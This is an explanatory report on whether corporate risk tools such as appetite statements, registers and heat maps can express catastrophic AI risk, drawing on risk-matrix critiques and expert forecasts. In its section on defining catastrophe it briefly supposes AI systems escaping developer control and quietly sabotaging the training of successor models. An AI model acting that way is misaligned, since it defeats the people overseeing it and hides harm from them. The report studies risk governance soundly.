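# Can corporate risk appetite frameworks express low-probability catastrophic AI risk?

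## What are risk appetite statements, risk registers and heat maps?

In enterprise risk management, a company decides how much risk to take and then checks whether it is keeping to that decision. Three tools are standard. A risk appetite statement records the broad amount and type of risk that the board of directors is willing to accept in pursuit of the company's aims. A risk register lists the company's risks, with an owner, a score and a planned response for each. A heat map, or risk matrix, is a coloured grid that ranks those risks by likelihood and impact. Companies mostly use these tools for ordinary business risks such as fraud, late suppliers, lawsuits and computer failures.

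Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, also have boards. But some of the harms these companies warn about, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that people can no longer control, are far outside ordinary business risk. Can a board use the usual vocabulary to state how much of that risk it accepts? Part of the difficulty is that the vocabulary is less settled than it looks.

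### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

The most widely used American framework comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and finance associations. Under COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), the board reviews, challenges and concurs with management's proposed risk appetite. COSO defines appetite as the types and amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organization will accept "in pursuit of value", as quoted by the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics. It defines tolerance as "the boundaries of acceptable variation in performance related to achieving business objectives". Tolerance works for measures such as website uptime, where an organization might aim for 99.9% and accept 99.8%, but it suits pandemics badly because there is no target number of them to vary around.

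ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, does not use the term "risk appetite" in *Risk management* (2018), the voluntary guideline that practitioners call ISO 31000. Under that guideline, an organization should specify how much risk, and of what type, it "may or may not take", and then set "risk criteria" for judging whether a given risk matters. ISO's older vocabulary, *Risk management* (2009), known as Guide 73, did define risk appetite. Wolters Kluwer (2021) quotes the definition, which covers how much risk, and of what kind, an organization is ready "to pursue or retain". ISO withdrew that vocabulary in November 2023.

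The concept of risk capacity comes from banking. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) grew out of a G20-backed effort to supervise financial institutions whose failure could endanger the whole system. It defines risk capacity as the most risk an institution can take on with its current resources before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors, shareholders, customers and others. Risk appetite must stay within that capacity, and numerical risk limits divide the appetite among business lines. The Board does not use the term "tolerance", explaining in a footnote that authors use "appetite", "tolerance" and "limits" with slightly different meanings and that two terms are clearer than three.

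The texts overlap enough for this report to use one set of definitions. Risk appetite is the broad statement, and risk tolerance is the measurable limit that puts it into practice, such as a maximum yearly probability of a stated harm. Bank supervisors use the term "risk limit" for something close to risk tolerance. Risk capacity is the largest loss the company could survive, although the supervisors draw the line earlier, at the point where a bank breaches its obligations but may still be solvent. All of these texts define the terms in relation to the organization's own value, objectives and resources.

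Companies make exceptions for harm to people. The mining company Rio Tinto defines risk appetite in the usual way, as the risks it is willing to take to meet its objectives. For health and safety, however, its *Risk management standard* requires managers to keep risk "As Low As Reasonably Practicable", which obliges them to make an effort to reduce risk but doesn't set an acceptable amount.

### One risk, from the boardroom and back

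*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an ordinary risk, website outages at a global retailer, as an example. In their risk appetite statement, the retailer's leaders declare that customers associate the company with reliability, so "service disruptions must be minimized" on its websites. This statement sets no numerical limit, but the risk tolerance does, allowing regional managers to permit outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers.

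The people who run the website then work out what could break the limit. They value the system, look for threats to it and weaknesses in it, and write the result down as a scenario in the risk register. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, set out the usual fields, which include likelihood, impact, exposure, response, cost and owner. With invented figures, the retailer's entry might look like this:

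| Field | Before the response | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A faulty software update takes the online shop down | The same |
| Owner | Head of online operations | The same |
| Length and reach | 8 hours, 20% of customers | 3 hours, 4% of customers |
| Likelihood | 20% a year | 5% a year |
| Impact | $2 million | $150,000 |
| Exposure | $400,000 a year | $7,500 a year |
| Response | None yet | Reduce: release updates in stages and keep a standby system, for $100,000 a year |

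Exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact, so 0.2 × $2 million gives $400,000. This is an average over many years, since in any single year the retailer loses either $2 million or nothing.

The heat map plots the same entry on a grid of likelihood and impact. Suppose the company uses five bands for each, and the middle bands are 10% to 30% a year for likelihood and $1 million to $5 million for impact. The outage starts in the central cell, which is probably amber, and the response moves it towards the green corner. Boards like heat maps because a manager with eighty such entries can see at a glance which ones are red, but the grid has known flaws with rare and extreme events.

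An outage of 8 hours for 20% of customers is outside the tolerance on both counts, so the retailer has to respond. There are four usual responses:

- **Avoid** the risk by giving up the activity that creates it.
- **Reduce** its likelihood or its impact with safeguards.
- **Transfer** part of it to someone else, typically an insurer.
- **Accept** it and carry on.

ISO has a longer list, which includes taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, and uses "sharing" where others write "transfer". "Sharing" is more accurate because an insurer may pay for part of the retailer's loss, but shoppers still cannot place orders.

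Organizations normally accept a risk when exposure falls within the tolerance. They avoid a risk when no affordable treatment can reduce it enough, which Quinn and colleagues expect to be rare. Quinn and colleagues also say that if neither safeguards nor insurance can bring the risk within the limit, the system's owner may go back to the managers above to revisit the limit. That is sensible for a web shop, but it means that in standard practice a tolerance is negotiable, and that the negotiation happens when the limit starts to bind.

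The left-hand column of the table is close to what risk managers call inherent risk, the risk that would exist if the company had done nothing about it. The right-hand column is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. Almost every company has already done something, so Quinn and colleagues prefer to start from "current" risk. Once a response is in place, the resulting risk becomes the starting point for the next review. For an AI model, inherent risk is the harm it could cause or enable without filters, access controls or monitoring. Its residual risk depends on how well those safeguards work, so estimating it requires measuring their effectiveness.

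Managers also use measurements to report back to the board. A key risk indicator shows how large a risk has become; the retailer might count failed updates each month. A key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works, such as the share of drills in which the standby system took over in time. Managers combine the registers of separate systems into one for the whole enterprise, and senior leaders compare it with the appetite they declared. Some events are reported to the board directly. A sample tolerance in the FAIR Institute's *Creating Cyber Risk Tolerance Statements* sets the same 4-hour limit for important applications and requires a full analysis of causes and a report to the board after any longer outage. Within a few years, the retailer will have a fair idea whether its estimate of "20% a year" was accurate.

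### What counts as catastrophic

For AI, the board would first have to say which harm it means, and the most readily available documents differ on this. Several developers have a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain sense and is not adopting any statutory definition.

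The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

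These gaps affect which events count as catastrophic. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53, at four times the law's death threshold. It would fall short of OpenAI's "thousands", and it is hard to read Anthropic's wording as covering it. An AI system that quietly corrupted the training of its successors but had not yet harmed anyone is the kind of case Anthropic describes when it lists sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". SB 53 would cover it only through a later incident that met the law's figures. A board that wrote "we have a very low appetite for catastrophic risk" would have said little until it chose among these definitions.

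A broad working definition of catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. This definition describes harm but doesn't set a limit. A limit could be a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm may be, or a capability threshold, which uses what a model can do as a stand-in for the harm it might cause. Anthropic mainly uses capability thresholds. One is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

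People often call such risks "low-probability", but that is also disputed. Researchers' published estimates range from far below 1% to well above 10%, and do not always cover the same period. The label also blurs the distinction between inherent and residual risk. Anthropic presents its recommendations to the industry as what it would take "to keep catastrophic risks reliably low". On this view, a low probability is something safeguards have to achieve. It would be odd for a company to assume a low probability at the outset and then use that assumption to justify doing less.

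### Where the outage and the catastrophe part ways

The most obvious difference is rarity. The retailer can count its own outages and other companies', but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. Ten years without a disaster also does little to distinguish a tolerable risk from one ten times larger. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the probability of ten years without one is about 99%; if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, it is still about 90%. ISO warns that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify and that this is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. It advises combining several techniques.

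Irreversibility is another problem. After an outage, the company restores the service, studies what went wrong and corrects the register. This cycle of monitoring and adjustment depends on the company and everyone else surviving to learn from the failure and being able to put it right. Mass death cannot be put right, and a lasting loss of human control might remove the people in a position to correct it. People might not even notice that loss of control. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage by an AI system would generally mean sabotage that nobody had noticed.

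The last difference is who gets hurt. A retailer's outage annoys shoppers, but the retailer also loses sales, so it has a reason to take roughly the right precautions. Externalized harm falls on people outside the company, and the company does not pay for it. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to develop a biological weapon, where society bears the harm rather than the AI developer. It also points out that most risk management techniques evolved to protect one particular person or company.

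The corporate tools can still be useful. The same AI Frontiers commentary argues that enterprise risk management has a lot to offer because companies already use it for broad and complicated sets of risks, and notes that, as of April 2025, AI developers did not routinely assign an owner to each area of risk. Developers could easily fill in the "owner" column, but it is much less clear whether they could put anything meaningful in the columns for likelihood, impact and exposure.

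### What boards currently hear about AI

The advice directors get on AI and risk appetite concerns harms other than catastrophic ones. Kolich (2025), in *IMHO*, a column for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, tells boards that they need no new process and can extend their existing risk appetite statement. The topics to add include privacy, security, data sovereignty, intellectual property, attribution, accuracy and climate. Kolich also suggests surveying customers on which uses of AI they find acceptable, and asking management for good news such as the return on AI investments. Throughout the column, Kolich worries that an unclear appetite will keep staff from using AI at all.

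In *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, an article in the magazine of the US National Association of Corporate Directors, Petro urges boards to define their appetite for AI risk explicitly. The examples come from health care, where deciding how accurate an AI tool should be seems technical but also affects stakeholders, operating costs and reputation. This is good advice that a hospital board could act on soon, but it is meant for organizations that use AI. A company that builds frontier models could write a careful statement on every item on Kolich's list and still not state how large a chance of mass death it is prepared to accept.

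## What happens to a rare catastrophe on a heat map or in a risk register?

Suppose the board of a frontier AI company puts mass death on its heat map. The grid has five bands for likelihood and five for impact, and managers multiply the two band numbers to get a score. NC State's *A simpler way to assess risks* describes this method as common. The bands and figures here are hypothetical.

| Band | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
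|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $1 billion |

Scores of 15 and above are red, scores from 5 to 14 are amber, and anything lower is green. The managers enter three risks:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss a year |
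|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 60% | $50 million | 5 × 3 = 15, red | $30 million |
| AI-enabled pandemic | 0.5% | $1 trillion | 1 × 5 = 5, amber | $5 billion |
| Data breach | 0.9% | $1.1 billion | 1 × 5 = 5, amber | $9.9 million |

Expected loss, which the retailer's register calls exposure, is likelihood multiplied by impact. The pandemic's expected loss is more than 160 times the outage's, yet it gets a third of the outage's score. It gets the same score as a data breach whose expected loss is about 500 times smaller. The grid would put the pandemic in the wrong place even if the 0.5% likelihood were exactly right, which is a large assumption.

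Part of the problem is that the top impact band, "over $1 billion", has no ceiling, so losses of $1.1 billion and $1 trillion get the same impact rating. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the basis for much of the later criticism, uses the term "range compression" when very different risks get identical ratings. Open-ended top bands are normal. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices. Its main example, a typical drilling matrix, counts any loss above $20 million as "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, would score the same as a $21 million loss.

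Scales for harm to people have the same defect. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, adapted a scheme from Britain's National Health Service that puts an incident leading to a single death in the highest severity band, so an incident that killed a million people could not be rated more severe.

The likelihood scale fails in its lowest band, "under 1%", which covers both a 0.9% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. Because that band is numbered 1, the highest possible score in it is 5, even for human extinction. The cell would turn red only if the company put the yearly chance of the pandemic at 5% or more.

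Multiplying band numbers is also a problem, because they only give an order, like finishing places in a race. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), which lists 24 such problems, points out that people wouldn't multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that multiplying looks plausible once numbers replace the words.

### What Cox proved

A company might try to fix this by recolouring the grid so that rare catastrophes turn red. Cox asked what a matrix has to look like if its colours are to agree with likelihood multiplied by impact. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the argument, sets out three conditions:

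- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Between-ness: a line that starts in green and climbs to red, with likelihood and impact both rising, has to cross some other colour on the way.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get equal colours. No grid can achieve this fully, because the lines that join equal risks are downward-sloping curves and the edges of cells are straight, so Cox requires it only of red and green.

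The hypothetical grid breaks weak consistency. It rates a 51% chance of losing $11 million as red and a 0.9% chance of losing $900 million as green, even though the expected loss is $5.6 million for the first and $8.1 million for the second.

Cox derives from weak consistency alone that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one, and that no cell in the row for the lowest likelihood or the column for the lowest impact can be red. The second result prevents rare catastrophes from being rated red. Suppose the company colors the pandemic's cell red. That cell holds every risk with a likelihood under 1% and an impact over $1 billion, including a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1.1 billion, which has an expected loss of $1.10. The green cell in the lowest corner includes a 0.9% chance of losing $900,000, which has an expected loss of $8,100. A red risk would then have an expected loss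 thousands of times smaller than that of a green one. The same thing happens on any grid whose lowest likelihood band reaches down to zero.

When all three conditions hold, the theorem requires every cell in the lowest row and lowest column to be green, and allows no red cells in the next row or column. Three-colour grids of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 each have only one permissible colouring. The theorem uses scales that run from 0 to 1, so impact has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, the pandemic's cell also contains risks larger than many red ones, and the colouring rule makes a cell with such a mix of smaller and larger risks amber, the middle colour. A rare catastrophe can therefore be green or amber on a grid that follows the rules, but not red.

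Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises, meaning that random choices would do better. Vatanpour and colleagues restate Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and the bands of a 2-by-2 grid meet at 0.5, a hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 falls in a medium cell, although its risk (severity times frequency) is only 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 falls in the low cell with a risk of 0.14. Under this formula, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low.

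In most lists of hazards, the more severe events tend to be less frequent. Vatanpour and colleagues add that risk management itself strengthens this pattern by making serious events rarer. According to *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, the pattern is common in terrorism assessments. A deliberate AI-enabled pandemic would fall roughly into that category.

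The inversion was harder to find in real data. Vatanpour and colleagues plotted 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the risks the matrix rated medium were still larger than those it rated low. An inversion appeared only after the team generated extra data points from the pattern in the real ones. Range compression appeared straight away, as the "low" colour covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. A company with one enormous risk and many small ones is therefore more likely to encounter compression than inversion.

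### Rankings that depend on the design

Thomas and colleagues give a drilling example with three possible outcomes when a well loses fluid. Severe fluid loss has a 40% chance and costs $1 million to $5 million. Trouble controlling the well has a 10% chance and costs $5 million to $20 million. A blowout has a 5% chance and costs more than $20 million. Likelihood and cost are each rated on a six-point scale where 6 is worst, then multiplied. The outcomes score 20, 15 and 12 respectively, so the blowout ranks lowest.

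Some companies number their scales the other way, with 1 as the worst. The same outcomes then score 6, 8 and 5, and because a low score now means a high priority, the blowout comes first. Five of the 30 papers used this numbering. Nothing about the well has changed. (On the middle values that Thomas and colleagues use elsewhere, $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, the blowout also has the largest expected loss, at $2.5 million.)

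The width of the bands also affects how risks rank. Thomas and colleagues set each band's upper limit at a fixed multiple of the limit below it, then varied the multiple. When 1 was the worst score, raising the impact scale's multiple from 3.0 to 3.4 moved the blowout from last place to first. They know of no established rule for choosing the widths. All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's conditions, and eight had a layout in which a yellow cell can hold a larger expected loss than red ones.

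The people who score risks also add distortions. In the six papers that gave enough detail, 83% of the likelihood scores were in the middle of the scale. NC State warns that people who are unsure about a risk tend to give it a 3. On the hypothetical grid, an unsure manager who gave the pandemic a 3 for likelihood would be putting its yearly chance at 5% to 20%, and the cell would turn red. A colleague who was just as unsure but gave it a 1 would leave it at the bottom of amber, and the board would learn little about pandemics from either colour.

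### Shared causes on separate lines

A risk register also gives each risk its own line, so it doesn't show how risks combine, whatever colours it uses. Suppose an AI developer's register lists three failures, each with a 5% chance of happening in a given year: the model stops refusing dangerous requests, the filter on biological questions lets them through, and the monitoring team misses the user. A disaster requires all three. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

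Now suppose the three safeguards' failures share a cause. In any year, there is a 4% chance that a new model turns out far more capable than its tests showed, and each safeguard then has an 80% chance of failing. In other years, each has a slightly less than 2% chance of failing. The register still lists each safeguard's overall chance of failure as 5%, but the chance that all three fail together is about 2%, more than 160 times higher than if the failures were independent.

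This simplification is common in practice. Thomas and colleagues note that the drilling example treats its outcomes as independent, although a blowout implies that the crew has already lost control of the well. Risks on a matrix also cannot be added together. Vatanpour and colleagues report that ISO's own guidance lists this as a limitation of matrices, since no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one.

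Shared causes also complicate the choice of safeguards. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, considers two common rules for spending a safety budget. One is to choose the set of measures that reduces risk most, and the other is to rank the measures and buy from the top until the money runs out. The rules conflict when the measures' effects are correlated. A company that follows the ranking might buy two excellent filters that fail on the same prompts and miss a mediocre safeguard that works when both filters fail.

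### Irreversible harm and the review cycle

The retailer's register improves over time because its errors show up often and do little damage. If managers estimate a 5% yearly chance of a website outage and the site fails two years in a row, they have strong evidence that the estimate is too low, since the chance of that happening would be only 1 in 400 if the estimate were right.

For an AI-enabled pandemic, the register would get the same correction only after a pandemic had killed people. Until then, the main evidence at each annual review is that no disaster has happened, which tempts managers to leave the likelihood unchanged or lower it. Wolters Kluwer's *Risk matrices* describes an extreme version of this, in which scales based on past frequency give an event the lowest possible score just because it has never happened.

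The yearly figure also hides how the risk builds up. A manager who reviews the entry every January will see 0.5% each time, but the chance of at least one pandemic is about 14% over 30 years and 39% over a century. The build-up matters little for outages, because the company recovers from each one before the next. A company can pay for outages that average $30 million a year as they come, but it couldn't survive a $1 trillion loss, even one that comes once every two centuries and so averages $5 billion a year.

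Part of the cycle still works, because failed safeguards, blocked attempts at misuse and alarming test results are all recoverable, and a company can review them as it would an outage. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend continuous assessment that starts before training, so that some of the learning happens before a model can do harm. Companies could also add a "reversible?" column to the register to help separate irreversible risks from the rest. Even so, near misses test only the parts of the causal chain that have already operated. A company can learn a good deal from them about how often a filter fails, but much less about how often a failed filter leads to a pandemic.

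### What logarithmic bands repair

Defenders of matrices have a reasonable case that they prompt useful discussion, but this benefit depends on the risk reaching the meeting. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices promote robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Even Thomas and colleagues, who recommend that the industry stop using matrices, concede that any approach that gets people talking about risks will be helpful. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. However, if the board discusses only the risks in red cells, it will not discuss a pandemic rated amber.

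The ranking is easier to fix than the critics' tone suggests. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) shows that logarithmic axes, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one below, separate hazards of very different sizes better than equal-width bands do. Most of the hypothetical grid's impact bands already rise by factors of ten, so logarithmic bands alone are not enough. Extending the impact scale would put $1 trillion in band 8, but with a likelihood band of 1 the catastrophe would still score 8, well below the outage's 15. The company also has to extend the likelihood scale downwards and add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them.

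Addition works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The score is the sum of the exponents when each number is written in scientific notation. For the pandemic, 0.5% is 5 × 10⁻³ and $1 trillion is 10¹², so the score is −3 + 12 = 9.

| Risk | Likelihood exponent | Impact exponent | New score | Old score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled pandemic | −3 | 12 | 9 | 5 | $5 billion |
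| Service outage | −1 | 7 | 6 | 15 | $30 million |
| Data breach | −3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | $9.9 million |

The pandemic now clearly ranks first, and a one-in-a-billion risk no longer shares its row. This is an improvement, though it requires a larger grid. Car makers already use a similar method. Krisper describes an automotive safety standard that adds logarithmic ranks for severity, exposure and controllability.

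Some errors remain. A score of 6 covers expected losses from $1 million to just under $100 million, so the outage and the breach tie even though one is three times the other. Risks two points apart are always in the right order, but risks one point apart may not be. A 0.9% chance of losing $9 billion scores 6, with an expected loss of $81 million, while a 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 billion scores 7, with an expected loss of about $12 million. Readers also make mistakes. In a study by the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at the University of Cambridge, members of the public who used a matrix to decide which of two risks was worse got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. The Winton Centre also found that coloured cells biased people towards moving risks from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most prone to this.

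Other problems are unrelated to bands. Adding exponents does not show when risks share a cause, and it creates a new way to make a risk look smaller. If the company splits the pandemic into ten equally likely routes, each has a likelihood of 0.05% and scores 8, one point lower than the pandemic scored as a single entry, although the total risk is unchanged. The score also leaves out irreversibility, so a certain loss of $5 billion every year scores 9, the same as a 0.5% chance of losing $1 trillion.

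The repair also needs better inputs than the old grid did. Someone has to decide whether the likelihood is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and whether to enter the world's trillion-dollar loss or the company's much smaller one. A score of 9 ranks the pandemic above other entries, but a board would still have to decide separately what score is acceptable.

Wolters Kluwer mentions a blunter remedy, which is to give the worst severity band top priority whatever the probability. This deliberately breaks Cox's first condition by putting a red cell in the lowest row. That may be a sensible trade-off when a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary meeting, while missing a real risk would mean millions of deaths. But it only works if the worst band is reserved for real catastrophes, because with a threshold of $1 billion, the data breach would get top priority too.

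### Advice to AI companies

In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They "strongly recommend" three of these techniques: classifications of risks, the Delphi technique for collecting expert forecasts, and risk matrices. They also stress that the ten techniques are not enough without others, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

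Koessler and Schuett's matrix differs from the hypothetical one in ways that answer some of the criticisms. An earlier matrix for AI risks counted a death as "catastrophic", so they suggest a higher band called "global". They would also let companies weight consequence more heavily than likelihood, so that a "global" risk of middling likelihood could outrank a very likely "major" one. Because the likelihood of the final catastrophe may be highly speculative, they propose separately rating the likelihood of each of its sources, such as users bypassing a particular safeguard. They warn that these ratings are comparable only if companies describe all the sources in similar detail, so the splitting problem applies here too.

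Where likelihood is too uncertain even for that, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing it with vulnerability, rated high, medium or low according to how well the safeguards work. This is probably their most useful change, since a company can test a safeguard but cannot run trials of a pandemic. But a cell marked "global consequence, medium vulnerability" contains no probability, so a board could not compare it with a tolerance such as "no more than 1 in 100,000 a year". Koessler and Schuett assume that the company has already defined its appetite and tolerance, and leave how it should do so to further research.

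Since then, developers have shown little public sign of adopting the corporate versions of these tools. In April 2025 they did not routinely assign even risk owners, as the AI Frontiers commentary noted, and Anthropic's capability thresholds have no likelihood axis.

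## Can anyone put a probability on catastrophic harm from AI?

The hypothetical heat map used a likelihood of 0.5% a year for an AI-enabled pandemic because that made the arithmetic easy. To estimate the real likelihood, a company can count how often the event has happened, ask experts, or model the steps that lead from an AI system to the harm and estimate the probability of each. These methods overlap in practice, since a model's inputs come from counts and experts.

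### Counting years without a disaster

A record with no disasters in it does put a ceiling on the risk, though a high one. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, that it never changes, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would give the actual record a chance of less than 5%. The highest value they keep is the one for which

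(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is about 3/n.

That bound falls below 1 in 1,000 only after about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The public has had ChatGPT since November 2022. Four years is too short for the 3/n shortcut, but the full equation gives an upper bound of 53% a year, so the record so far rules out very little. Insurers have the same shortage of loss data.

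Even a 3,000-year record would help only if the risk stayed constant, but developers replace their models every few months. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2027. Counting past events cannot measure the risk of human extinction at all, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinctions, however high the risk was.

Counting past events is more useful for parts of the chain. Security firms and police forces record ransomware attacks, and there are historical cases of people who tried to make biological weapons. These records can be a starting point for estimating what AI adds.

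### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 people completed the three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but experts rated only those in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level of harm was in the next five years.

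"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. These are the averages for four of the highest-rated risks, with 95% confidence intervals where Saeri and colleagues' main text gives them:

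| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five still had more than 10%, and none fell below 5%.

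A 21.5% probability over five years is about 4.7% a year if the annual probability is constant. On the hypothetical heat map, that would put dangerous capabilities in the second likelihood band and, with the top impact band, give them a score of 10. The cell would still be amber, and its score would be five points lower than that of a service outage.

The definition of catastrophe is a weakness in these figures. A loss of $100 billion and a million deaths are very different events, and an expert thinking mainly of money could rate a harm as catastrophic much more readily than one thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent.

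The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they show only how far the panel's average might have moved with a different selection of experts. Whether the panel is right is much more uncertain. Individual experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no tested record as forecasters, and some had put themselves forward. Such people may worry more than their colleagues. The description of "pragmatic mitigations" was deliberately brief, so each expert could imagine a different set of policies.

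Combining the rows as if the risks were independent would also be wrong. For 18 risks, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, this would give an 85% chance of at least one. The categories overlap (an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits two of them) and catastrophes probably share causes, so Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way.

### Is "low-probability" the right label?

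Forecasting tournaments, in which participants give probabilities for precisely described events, have produced much lower figures for much worse events. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, for definitions of catastrophe that can require 800 million deaths. They also cite an estimate from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century.

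Some well-known people have given higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within three decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure would be hard to enter in a risk register because it specifies neither a harm nor a date. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider disaster the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, but they give no percentage.

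Biological risk has the most carefully specified estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but one already had. A risk of 1.5% a year amounts to a 36% chance of at least one such epidemic over 30 years.

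"Low-probability" fairly describes hundreds of millions of deaths by 2030, if the tournament forecasters are right, but not an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at some point in the next few decades. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on how public bodies should assess extreme risks, calls the claimed probabilities of AI disaster "very far from tiny".

Part of the disagreement is about which forecasters to believe. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median biorisk expert gave human extinction from engineered pathogens a 1% chance, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions) gave it 0.01%. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, so at least one group must be badly wrong.

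There is a little evidence on which group to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, both groups predicted the result of a randomized trial of whether AI models help people with laboratory work. The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. This favours the lower figures, but only weakly, since skill at predicting one laboratory trial might not extend to predicting extinction. Encouragingly, the range of forecasts of an outbreak narrowed notably after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's answers.

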